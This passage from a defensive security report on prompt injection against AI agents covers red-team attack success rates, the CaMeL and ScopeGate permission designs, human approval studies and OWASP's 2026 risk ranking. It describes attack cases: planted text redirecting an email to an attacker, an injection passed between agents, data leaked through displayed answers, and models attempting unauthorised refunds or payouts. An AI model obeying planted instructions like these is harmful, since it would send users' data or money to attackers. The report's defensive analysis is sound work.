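In an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan explain that a model receives a sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, and "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". Developers can put markers around outside text, but an attacker can include the same markers. Developers can also train the model to rank their instructions above others, but an attacker can claim that rank. If developers add a second model to check the first, an attacker can try to fool both. Since an agent has to read outside text to be useful, attackers will always have some way to send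 it instructions.

This is close to David C's reason for doubting that prompt injection will ever get a fix like the one for SQL injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Gray Swan, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that developers should therefore treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the system around it. The researchers also support work on more resistant models, but consider it insufficient by itself.

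The argument from tokens assumes that future models will still receive instructions and data in one undivided sequence, although a new design might separate them. It also assumes that an imitated marker is equal to a real one. An application can strip imitations out of incoming text before adding its own markers, but the model may still not respect a real marker every time. Most importantly, the argument addresses whether a successful attack text exists, not how hard it is to find. A model may be resistant enough if finding such a text takes years.

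Falling attack success rates are the best evidence that a more resistant model helps. The Decoder reports that the success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5, and that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If rates keep falling like this, injection could become too unreliable for most criminals to use, even if nobody proves it impossible.

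If each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says of the company's own alignment tests that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A larger difficulty is that an attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. Opus 5 scored 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark in July. By September the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the same model scored 4.8%. Other changes to the test, such as the use of older models for blocked requests, may explain some of the increase.

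Gray Swan's second automated attacker for coding provides stronger evidence. The company trained it for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios as the first.

| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

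Opus 5 looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 against the first attacker, but much weaker against the second. Anthropic regards the second attacker as a stress test and does not expect such rates in practice, because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used to score it. That is a good reason not to treat 90.93% as a forecast, but a low score on an older test still does not show that the problem is nearly solved.

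The probes sharply cut the share of attempts that succeeded, but they did much less to stop a persistent attacker. Against Fable 5.1, such an attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios with the probes, compared with 38 without them.

How much risk a company can tolerate depends on how much harm a single successful attack could do. That harm is far greater for an agent with an unrestricted refund tool than for one that only drafts summaries.

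## Moving the permission check outside the model

If some planted instructions will always get through, the application has to limit what the model can do after following one. Microsoft's deterministic defences for Copilot block particular leaks this way, and two research designs apply the same idea to every tool call. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed in 2025, limits what outside text can influence. ScopeGate, which an independent researcher published in June 2026, checks the values in each call against the company's rules.

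### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an assistant between two models. A privileged model plans the work without reading outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) repeats the CaMeL paper's example of a gap in that proposal. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have edited.

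In CaMeL, the privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It uses these to write a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program step by step.

| Step in the program | What carries it out | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting notes | Notes tool | The notes |
| Extract the document's name | Quarantined model | The notes |
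| Extract Bob's address | Quarantined model | The notes |
| Fetch the document | File tool | The file store, using a name from the notes |
| Send the document to the address | Email tool, if a rule allows it | |

The quarantined model must return each item in a fixed format, such as an email address, and the interpreter stores it without showing it to the privileged model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interpreter also tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their tags, so Bob's address still counts as outside data after the quarantined model extracts it.

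An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a second email, because the program was complete before any model read them. But the instruction could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the document would then go to the attacker. Willison's proposal left this gap, which CaMeL closes with a rule that runs just before the email tool. The rule receives the tool's name, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call. Here it might allow known addresses and ask the user about any other.

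CaMeL therefore includes per-call authorisation, and its rules can take into account where a value came from as well as what it is.

### What the guarantee covers

Part of CaMeL's protection holds even if a company writes no rules. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's designers, describes this part as control-flow integrity. Only the user's request and other trusted information determine which tool calls the program can contain. If the program branches, outside data may affect which branch runs, but it can't add one. CaMeL restricts the values in the tool calls only where the company has written rules for them.

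The fixed plan alone stops many attacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands sorted 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack. In 97, the attack needed a step that a plan for the user's task would never contain, such as a payment when the user had asked only for a summary of transactions. In the other 47, the plan could plausibly include the steps the attacker needed, so the rules had to stop the attack.

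CaMeL can't protect a user who tells the agent to obey outside text. If she asks it to pay the bill described in a file, and an attacker has replaced the file, the fraudulent payment is what she requested. CaMeL's designers exclude this case from the attacks they aim to stop. Garby and colleagues saw a more extreme version when they ran CaMeL with its rules off. A user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named.

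CaMeL checks tool calls, but EchoLeak sent data out when the browser displayed an answer. A quarantined model that had read the hostile email alongside private files could still have put the harmful image address in its summary. To stop the leak, the application would have to treat displaying an answer as a tool call with its own rule.

The guarantee also depends on the code that tracks the tags. Garby and colleagues found errors in it, including one that made outside values count as trusted once the program inserted them into a longer text. Nobody has proved that CaMeL's tracking is correct, and its designers listed such a proof as important future work.

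The guarantee also does not carry over from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no rules switched on, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database did not affect the agent that read it or the agent coordinating the work. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and planned an email sending the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing data between agents separately from instructions, and no attack in their benchmark succeeded against the revised system.

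### What CaMeL costs in finished tasks

Several teams have measured how much work agents still complete under CaMeL. Most used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the system's original completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. Later tests by other teams found lower rates. The largest of these tests, in *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), covered 15 open models, 13 of them small.

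| Test | Comparison | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 15 open models | No defence, then CaMeL with rules | From 59.4% to 24.9% |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 on banking tasks | CaMeL without rules, then with them | From 66.7% to 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 on banking tasks | CaMeL without rules, then with them | From 70.8% to 37.5% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, five models in multi-agent systems | No defence, then CaMeL without rules | Down 21.6 points on average |

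The security gains were large. In Xu and colleagues' test, 2,322 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against undefended agents, but only 20 succeeded against CaMeL. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL with its rules turned on blocked every attack in the runs that finished. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between security and task completion. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks were completed.

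Part of the drop in performance comes from planning. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before that output exists, and small models often fail at this. One of the models Xu and colleagues tested produced no working program in 68% of its runs. The drop is smaller with stronger planners. It was 13.4 points instead of 21.6 for the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

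The rules cause the rest of the drop in successful runs, and a better model may not reduce it. Both models that Garby and colleagues tested fell to exactly 18 successful runs out of 48 once the rules were on, which suggests that the rules set the limit. Some tasks require what the rules forbid, such as using a payment detail from a file that an outsider could have edited. A company can permit that use and accept the risk, or have a person confirm it.

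### What three frameworks leave to the developer

Many businesses build agents with open-source frameworks such as LangChain, its companion LangGraph, or LlamaIndex, which pass the model's tool calls to the developer's functions. The payments company Stripe offers a toolkit that connects agents to its service. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public code of these products to find out what happens between the model's request and the action.

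All three limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in each call are authorised. LangChain and LangGraph look up the requested tool by name, usually check that the values have the right form, and run it. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's values. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the permitted actions and the scope of the access key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount or customer the model supplies. The audit did not cover any checks on Stripe's servers.

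In the shop's case, a framework could confirm that `issue_refund` exists and that 1043 is a number, then send the refund. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain's standard code carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

Mellafe Zuvic doesn't classify these defaults as vulnerabilities, because the frameworks leave authorisation to the developer. This is partly unavoidable, since LangChain has no record of who placed order 1042. But a framework could still block any tool that changes something until the developer has supplied a rule for it. A forgotten rule would then cause an error during development instead of an unauthorised refund later.

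### ScopeGate's checks on a refund

ScopeGate is a small program between the model and the tools. It makes five checks in order, none of which uses a model. Suppose a signed-in customer owns only order 1042, which cost 40. A refund goes to the card that paid for the order, so the order number determines who receives the money.

| Check | The shop's rule for this session | A call it stops |
|---|---|---|
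| Permitted tool | Only `get_order` and `issue_refund` | A request to delete an order |
| Permitted recipient | Only order 1042 | `issue_refund(1043, 40)` |
| Amount ceiling | No refund above 100 | `issue_refund(1042, 400)` |
| Protection against repeats | Every refund needs an idempotency key | A refund without a key |
| Denial by default | Allow only calls that pass every check | A call that causes an error in the checker |

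The permitted-recipient check is the object-level check from the shop example. The permitted-tool check can serve as the function-level check if the rules differ by role. For example, if only staff may issue refunds, the shop leaves `issue_refund` out of the rules for customers' sessions.

A ceiling of 100 stops a refund of 400 but allows one of 90 on an order that cost 40, so the shop should compare the amount with the price paid. An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a payment system recognise a repeated request. ScopeGate checks only that the key is present, so the payment system has to reject duplicates. If the shop's software created a new key for every attempt, an agent stuck in a loop could still refund the same order several times. Denial by default matters because developers overlook cases. An early version of ScopeGate accepted a malformed amount, and Mellafe Zuvic corrected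 it after his own tests exposed the mistake.

The rules must also come from a source the model can't influence. The shop can load the list of permitted orders from its database when the customer signs in and keep it fixed for the conversation. If the model could change the list, a planted instruction could make it add order 1043 and then request the refund.

CaMeL and ScopeGate protect against different attackers. CaMeL treats the user's input as trusted, so a customer who types another customer's order number, such as 1043, can see that order unless the shop has written a rule about ownership. ScopeGate blocks this request. But if she asks only when her parcel will arrive, and text planted in a support ticket makes the agent refund her order, the refund call passes all of ScopeGate's checks as long as the software supplies a key. CaMeL's plan for a delivery question would not include a refund.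 A shop concerned about both attacks could combine a fixed plan with checks on ownership and amount.

### How often models attempt unauthorised calls

Mellafe Zuvic also tested 27 models on planted text that presented a harmful action as a step needed to finish the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action 60.3% of the time, and the 15 flagship models 18.9% of the time. These rates count attempts in a sandbox, so they show how often an outside check would have something to stop.

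The gap suggests that a company needs such a check more when it chooses a cheap model to handle many customers. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the paper gives no confidence interval for it and both groups include models with high rates. Mellafe Zuvic chose the cheaper group by price and suitability for heavy use, without evidence of which models companies run.

The tests of ScopeGate itself are small. It denied all 48 unauthorised calls in a prepared set and all 29 from another model that adjusted its attack after each denial. In a simulated payment agent, two cheaper models each attempted an unauthorised payout in all 10 trials, and ScopeGate denied every one. It also allowed all 10 legitimate calls in a separate check.

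These results show mainly that the code does what its author intended, since a simple comparison will always reject an account that isn't on the list. They provide little evidence about whether a real company's list would be right. With only 10 legitimate calls, the true rate of wrongful denials could be as high as about 26%. Mellafe Zuvic alone produced the model sweep, the audit and ScopeGate, so independent tests would be valuable.

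An outside check also can't make a hesitant model complete its tasks, so even a perfect check would have raised SudoBench's joint pass rate to only about 63%.

### Whose rights the agent carries

A check in the agent's software protects only the calls that pass through it. If the agent holds a shared administrator account, one forgotten tool or faulty rule exposes every order. The shop can reduce this risk by giving the agent a temporary credential that lets it read and refund only the signed-in customer's orders and expires when her session ends. The order system then rejects a request for another customer's order, such as order 1043, even if the agent's software has no check.

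An agent with only the user's rights can't be a confused deputy, because it has no authority that the user lacks. Quarkslab's medical assistant, for example, could not have opened another patient's record if its credential had been limited to the signed-in patient.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that holding a credential is not enough to justify a call. The system also has to establish whose authority the agent is using and what that person delegated. It calls for every important action to be traceable to a person, who can contest it afterwards. If the agent uses a shared account, the order system's log might show thousands of refunds by "support-agent" and no customer's name.

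The user's full rights may still be too broad. In EchoLeak and the ServiceNow ticket test, planted text exploited rights the user already had, so the agent's credential should cover only what the task needs. An administrator who asks an agent to sort tickets could let it read them and set their category, but not copy text into other records.

The limit must still apply when one agent passes work to another. *MasDrift* (2026) proposes that authority must never widen as it passes down a chain of agents. Under this rule, the more powerful agent in the ServiceNow test would have had only the ticket-sorting agent's permissions while working for it.

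Some jobs, such as an overnight check for lost parcels, have no signed-in user. The agent doing such a job needs its own account, and the shop has to decide how limited that account's permissions should be. A credential that represents a user is also only as reliable as the login behind it. An outsider who exploited the BodySnatcher flaw would have received the impersonated employee's rights.

### The work of writing rules

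Somebody has to write these rules and keep them correct. CaMeL's designers concede that this is a burden. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies. Tallam and Miller warn that a large organisation with hundreds of APIs could have duplicated and inconsistent rules. They give no evidence from a real deployment, but the concern is plausible because every new tool or change of business policy can require another rule.

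Xu and colleagues found that letting the agent's own model write the rules for each request was unsafe for the mostly small models they tested. Progent works this way, and its model-written rules let attacks through on 14 of 15 models. The rules were also too strict in places, blocking 25% to 77% of the agents' attempts to change something while under attack.

CapLite, an alternative from Xu and colleagues, derives its rules from tools' existing descriptions. Its software lets an agent send or change something only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other value that determines whom or what the action affects. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but agents completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defence. Like CaMeL, CapLite trusts the user, so the shop would still need its own rule about who owns which order.

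The burden depends on how much the agent does. The shop has two tools, and its rules about ownership and price probably already exist in the software its human staff use. A general office assistant that can search, write, share and send on any subject is much harder to cover. This is a reason to build narrower agents, though they lose some of the general assistant's convenience.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

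Even correct rules for single calls can miss a harmful combination of them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. ScopeGate's checks would allow this because the tool and the recipient are both permitted.

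If the system tracks where data came from, the report can inherit a tag from the raw rows, and a rule can then stop it from going to the auditor. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps such a history. When it blocked suspicious actions, the share of test cases in which one agent carried out a harmful action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Permitted steps can also combine to defeat a rule, even when no data leaves the system. In an example from *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), a company must escalate any account with three or more material exceptions. Several parts of an automated process are each allowed to classify an exception as immaterial, and each does so once, leaving only one material exception. The final step correctly finds fewer than three and doesn't escalate the account, although no single part had the authority to decide against escalation.

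Other rules require an action to happen eventually. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's rule that an agent must resolve or escalate every incident before finishing. An agent breaks this rule by omitting a call, so checking each call individually can't detect the violation. Their extension of CaMeL, CaMeLoT, examines the whole program before it runs and can send it back for repair. This works because CaMeL writes its plan in advance. An agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one has no such plan to check.

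One kind of violation can't be detected from a single run, even with a complete record of it. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why she is busy. If the assistant offers different free times depending on whether one of her busy hours is a confidential interview or an ordinary meeting, it leaks information about the reason. Each list is acceptable by itself, and the leak appears only when someone compares the two. Pandey and colleagues prove that a checker that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any leak of this kind, however capable it is.

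The proof still allows a simple fix for the calendar. If the calendar tool returns only "free" or "busy", the assistant never learns the reason and can't reveal it. A checker that keeps track of earlier steps can detect most of the other violations in the paper within one run. In a live test, an agent combined permitted steps in a way that exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs, and a guard that considered the steps together stopped this completely.

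*ToolGuardian* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from its own experiments, in which single calls were easier to check than combinations. Per-call authorisation is still worth having, because it would have stopped the simpler failures, such as one patient opening another's record. The shop can add a few rules about totals, such as a monthly limit on each customer's refunds.

### What people approve

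When no rule settles a case, designers often have a person decide. For instance, CaMeL can ask the user about an unknown recipient. This helps only if the person can tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers. Each used one of four displays to judge 12 requests from an agent, half of which were harmful.

| What the person saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
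|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those values, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With an ordinary approval prompt, people approved more than half of the harmful requests. Better displays lowered that rate, mostly by giving people more information. Arranging the information around the consequence of the request may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the difference between those two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. They might do worse at work, where harmful requests are rare and employees have other things to do.

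Sometimes the approver can't see an action's effect because the request doesn't mention it. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) compared 111 approval records, mostly for commands run by coding agents, with what then happened. In 40 cases, the record left out at least one type of effect. In one of these, a person approved installing a software package, and the installation also ran a script that changed a file. After allowing for general knowledge of what such commands do, 17 records were still incomplete.

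The researchers also built a system that predicts these effects and shows them before approval. It prompted for another approval in 17 of 18 test cases, including nine in which the command had no additional type of effect. This many extra prompts could make the problem worse, because people who see them constantly start approving them without reading. The CaMeL paper lists this fatigue among its system's limitations.

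Tallam and Miller suggest reserving the strictest approval for actions that are irreversible or reach outsiders, and allowing low-risk reading after a basic check. The shop could refund small amounts automatically within its rules and send larger ones to a support worker. The worker would need to see the price paid, the carrier's report and the customer's earlier refunds, none of which appear in `issue_refund(1042, 400)`. The customer can't approve the refund, since she would be authorising a payment to herself.

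## How common and how severe these failures are

Permission checks cost money and can leave tasks unfinished, so a company has to decide how much effort to put into the application and how much into finding a safer model. Steve Wilson, who co-led OWASP's 2026 ranking of risks and is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, argues that the hardest problems are now outside the model (reported in The Next Web by Constantin, 2026). The ranking is a useful test of his claim because it was the first edition to compare expert opinion with records of what had gone wrong.

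### What OWASP counted

OWASP (2026) published its new Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, the project also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to sort the records, and that 6,639 had enough detail to be sorted. The ranking excludes the other 1,075, about 14%.

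The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the result and the records for one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to outweigh the judgment of hundreds of people who work on these systems.

The table sorts the ten entries by the layer where a fix could prevent the harm. OWASP did not assign these layers. The descriptions are based mainly on the summary by Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools.

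| Rank in 2026 (2025) | Risk | Layer | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) | Prompt injection | Both | The model follows the text, and the application determines what it can then do |
| 2 (2) | Sensitive information disclosure | Both | The data may come from training, or from retrieval, tool calls and logs |
| 3 (6) | Excessive agency | Application | An agent has more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs |
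| 4 (3) | Supply chain | Both | A downloaded model or another component may have been tampered with |
| 5 (4) | Data and model poisoning | Both | An attacker can corrupt training data or the documents used for retrieval |
| 6 (10) | Unbounded consumption | Application | Nothing caps the computing that an attacker or a looping agent can use |
| 7 (9) | Misinformation | Both | The model makes the error, and the application may act on it unchecked |
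| 8 (7) | Hidden context exposure | Application | Developers put secrets or rules in instructions that users can extract |
| 9 (8) | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Application | A search index gives users passages they may not read |
| 10 (5) | Improper output handling | Application | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

Five of the list's ten entries belong to the application layer alone, and none belongs to the model layer alone. This supports Wilson's claim less than it appears to, because the list only covers risks to applications. It has no entry for a model that helps someone make a weapon or attack a third party, so it can't be used to judge whether that danger is larger or smaller than the ten it ranks.

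The list is better evidence of how the ten risks combine. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a close reading for developers, describes a diagram in which OWASP places ways into a system on the outside, final harms at the centre, and amplifiers in between. The table classes all four amplifiers as application-layer risks: excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling. An injection that reaches a system with none of these weaknesses may produce only a wrong answer.

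### Where the vote and the records disagreed

Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it would not have made the top ten if risks were ranked only by number of records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is plausible, but the number would also be low if few criminals had tried prompt injection or if most injections had gone unnoticed.

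The sorting could also have lowered the count. EchoLeak combined an injection, a disclosure and an unsafe display of the answer, so it fits at least three of OWASP's entries. If a classifier filed such a case only under disclosure, the injection would not be counted.

Misinformation had the opposite result, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the records, the widest gap on the list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) illustrates the danger with an assistant that reports a nonexistent critical flaw in a company's code, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for. An agent with permission to change the code could do more damage.

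The source of the records probably explains part of the gap. A database of AI harms includes cases where a model was confidently wrong, which a vulnerability database would seldom list. The finding is still a reason against simply prioritizing the application layer, because these errors begin in the model and practitioners seem to underrate them.

Mend, another security vendor, goes further, writing in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. OWASP's published results don't establish this, because they cover how often each kind of failure appears, and a frequent failure can be cheap.

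The rise of excessive agency from sixth place to third is the strongest support for Wilson, since the vote and the records both favored a higher ranking. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objected to the ranking in comments to ReversingLabs. He thinks an agent needs wide powers to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could make it less secure. That may be true of an agent that maintains software, but not of one that only answers questions about deliveries.

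Improper output handling fell furthest, from fifth to last, even though OWASP widened the entry. The entry now covers software that automatically fetches web addresses in a model's answer, which is how data could leave both Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agentforce. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, says the entry fell because other risks on the list are more urgent. It is still one of ten serious risks, so companies still need to address it.

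### What counts as an incident

OWASP said it had tested its experts' views against "thousands of real-world incidents". But a record in a vulnerability database shows only that somebody found a flaw, and often nobody has exploited it. EchoLeak, for example, has a record but no known victims.

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026), another public collection, uses the term "incident" broadly. It had 7,725 entries in June, close to OWASP's total, although nothing establishes that OWASP used it. It includes actual breaches, published vulnerabilities, attacks demonstrated by researchers and findings from security tests. Some entries come from the lists of attacks built into two testing tools, with one entry for each type of test. An entry may therefore represent thousands of stolen accounts or a technique that nobody has used against a business. The collection labels each entry by category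 and by how thoroughly someone has vetted it, so careful users can separate the different kinds.

Publicity affects which flaws anyone records. Security companies attract customers by finding flaws in well-known products, which gives them a reason to study products from Microsoft and Salesforce more closely than those from a small supplier. A high number of recorded flaws may therefore reflect the attention a product receives as much as its weakness.

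On the other hand, CVE counts miss flaws that vendors fix silently. A vendor that runs its own service can fix a flaw without asking customers to install anything, and it may never publish a record. SalesBleed, for example, has no CVE number and became public only because Zenity wrote about it. A flaw in a company's in-house assistant, like the one in McKinsey's Lilli, affects no other buyers and is even less likely to get a CVE number.

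Some losses go unreported because nobody notices them, which could easily have happened with EchoLeak or the Asana bug. Model-layer harms can also go unnoticed, because if a model gives someone dangerous help in a private conversation, the provider may be the only other party able to find out. Nobody has measured these biases, so there is no sound way to correct the totals for them.

### Planted text, attempts and losses

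Google researchers searched several versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for indirect prompt injections. They found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Most of what such a search finds is harmless. Google reports that many of the early matches were in research papers, educational blogs and security articles, which quote injections to explain them. The 32% refers to injections the researchers classed as malicious. Taken alone, it could mean dozens of additional pages or thousands.

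Few of the attacks were advanced. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying they saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Some pages tried to make an AI delete every file on a user's computer, but the researchers thought this was unlikely to work. In a separate study, the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites and suspects that attackers used organised tools. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Google expects attacks to increase in number and quality, partly because criminals can use agents to automate their work.

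Google's search of public web pages also could not have found the texts in EchoLeak and SalesBleed, which would have been in a private mailbox and a customer database. Google left social media for a later study. Its figure therefore measures interest in one route of attack and may miss the routes that matter most to companies.

Reports often treat four kinds of evidence as if they were the same.

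| Evidence | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstrated flaw | EchoLeak | Whether any criminal used it |
| A planted instruction | A malicious page in Google's search | Whether an agent ever read it |
| An attempted attack | A hostile email that an agent retrieves while working | Whether the agent obeyed and the application let it act |
| A confirmed loss | The stolen Instagram accounts at Meta | How much harm the owners suffered |

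A simple calculation shows how far apart the second and fourth can be. Suppose there are 10,000 planted pages, and agents read 1% of them once each. The agents obey 5% of the pages they read, and in 20% of those cases the application lets them do harm. The expected number of losses is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 1

These numbers are invented, but the calculation applies generally. If the number of planted pages rises by 32% and nothing else changes, expected losses rise from 1 to 1.32. If instead agents read ten times as many of the pages, because more people use them to browse, expected losses rise from 1 to 10. A more resistant model would lower the third number, and tighter permissions would lower the fourth. Google measured changes only in the first number.

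The confirmed cases fit the view that injection is not yet the main source of losses. Nobody has reported a victim of EchoLeak, SalesBleed or ReLeak, which all relied on planted text. At Meta, outsiders took over accounts without planting any text. But these few well-publicised cases are not a representative sample, and theft through a hidden instruction is harder to notice than a stolen account.

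### Rare harms that could be far larger

People who hold the opposing view agree that missing permission checks are common but argue that model-layer harms are more serious. A leak at one company exposes that company's records, whereas a model that helped someone release a dangerous virus, or disable hospitals and power stations, could harm people who had never used it.

To compare these risks, we need to consider severity as well as frequency, because expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its cost. Suppose application failures cause 1,000 losses a year averaging $100,000 each, or $100 million in total, and that misuse of a model could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

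| Chance of the catastrophe in a year | Expected cost per year | Compared with $100 million from application failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Ten times as large |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | Equal |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | A tenth as large |

The ranking depends entirely on the annual probability of a catastrophe, which cannot be estimated from incident records. Three years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising at any of the three rates. Even if the annual chance were 63%, about one in twenty three-year periods would pass without one. Measuring losses in money also leaves out much of the harm when people die.

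Smaller cases of misuse have already happened. Claw Times summarises an OWASP review of incidents from early 2026. In one, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools to prepare attacks on Mexican government agencies, and the operation exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. OWASP filed it under excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure. Under this report's definitions, a model that helps an intruder break into someone else's systems is a model-layer harm, but a count based on OWASP's labels could place it in the application layer.

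The evidence on biological weapons comes from tests instead of incidents. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached its lower risk threshold, which concerns existing chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic judged the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 not to have crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. He agrees but doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since a higher rating could make the model harder to sell.

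*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of the tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that practical laboratory work may remain an obstacle for untrained people even when a model will answer their questions.

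The trial cannot establish that current models are safe. It used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The participants were novices, so the result does not show how much a model would help a trained biologist who lacked one piece of knowledge. The lack of a statistically significant result also does not rule out a modest benefit, which could matter if many people tried.

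Frequent, small harms and rare, large ones also do not divide exactly by layer. Many model-layer failures, such as an invented fact in a summary, are common and minor. An application-layer failure could be catastrophic if an agent controlled a power station.

### Which comparison suits which decision

For a company setting up an assistant, incident records are more useful than estimates of catastrophe. An online shop can immediately remove a refund tool that its delivery assistant doesn't need, but it can't retrain the model it buys. Withdrawing the assistant would also do little to prevent a biological attack, since an attacker could use the same model elsewhere. Excessive agency has risen in both the vote and the incident records, which is a good reason to start by removing unnecessary tools.

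A company's own exposure may be quite different from the ranking, so it should not follow the list from first to tenth. OWASP's diagram suggests starting with the harm the company could least tolerate and working outwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. For the shop, that harm might be refunds sent to strangers. For a law firm, whose assistant may have no payment tool, it would more likely be disclosure of a client's documents.

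An insurer, or a finance director setting a security budget, needs to know how much each failure costs as well as how often it happens. OWASP's ranking does not provide this information. A leak of ten thousand customer names and a leak of a single merger plan might each appear as one record.

The company that trains a model has the strongest reason to give severity more weight than frequency. The refusals it trains into the model apply in every product that uses the model, and it can test for dangerous abilities before release, which no customer can do on its behalf. If the company waited for a catastrophe to appear in an incident database, it would be too late to prevent it.

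Governments need both comparisons because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who neither sold nor bought the software. They can also improve the records. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Constantin points out that the law covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. Authorities should learn of more exploited flaws in commercial software, but a company that gives its own agent a service account with too many permissions could still lose data without the loss appearing in those reports.
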